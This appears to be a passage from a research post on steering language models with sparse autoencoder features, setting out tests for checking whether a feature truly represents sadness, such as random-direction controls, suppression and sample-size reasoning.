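*Enhancing SAE-based Steering via Neighbor Integrated Feature Selection* (August 2026) also finds that the usual method, picking the features whose activations correlate best with a behaviour, doesn't give the best steering. Features with directions similar to those of the top few often steer about as well, so selecting only the top few can miss useful features that have split off from them. Emotion studies that keep only the features with the highest average activation run the same risk.

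Even with better labels, SAE features score lower overall than prompting. Jørgensen and Hansen call feature steering "controlled damage" and consider it less useful for practical applications. They also failed to steer Llama 3.1 8B well with the Llama Scope SAEs. Presa and Oliveira produced emotional scenes with an SAE from that release, but their task didn't require the model to answer an unrelated question at the same time.

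Prompting's advantage over steering is a good reason to prompt for a sad story instead of steering the model, but it is much weaker evidence about whether a feature's label is right. A feature could represent sadness and still produce clumsier sad stories than a prompt does. Random features are the more relevant comparison for judging a label, because they show how often the same result would appear without any connection to sadness.

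The Stack Exchange forums cover subjects such as cooking, law, physics and sports, whose topics often have distinctive words, and none of the forums is about emotion. A label for baseball is probably easier to get right than one for sadness, because people can express sadness without any particular vocabulary and it overlaps with grief, boredom and resignation.

### Tests for an emotion label

These results suggest what researchers should check before they call a feature "sadness".

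| Test | A result that would count against the label |
|---|---|
| Measure firing on new texts about sadness and about similar emotions | The feature fires as strongly on texts about boredom |
| Steer at several strengths, positive and negative, stated relative to the stream's length | The scenes change from sadness to boredom at half the strength |
| Offer judges similar emotions and an option for "incoherent or no clear emotion" | They usually choose "resignation" or "incoherent" |
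| Repeat the steering with about 50 random directions of the same size | The random directions produce sadness about as often |
| Compare the variety of words with unsteered answers to the same prompts, and have people read a sample | The scenes are loops of sad words |
| Suppress the feature alone and together with related ones, on emotional and unrelated tasks | Recipes suffer as much as sad stories |

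A feature that fires on sad texts but produces consoling text when steered needs one label for its inputs and another for its effects. The mismatch doesn't mean the feature has failed. If a feature produces sad text only within a narrow range of steering strengths, its effect label should give that range.

The number of scenes matters as much as the choice of tests. Eighteen sad scenes out of twenty would put the feature's true success rate between about 70% and 97%, while two sad scenes out of two could come from a feature that succeeds only 16% of the time.

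There is some of the necessary evidence for Gemma's sadness feature, 10429. Steering with it produced sadness in all eight scenes across four strengths, and the judges could have chosen boredom instead. But Presa and Oliveira report no test of when the feature fires or what suppressing it does, and the two random controls they name are both in Llama. The SAE for Gemma 2 9B is public, so other researchers could run the missing tests.
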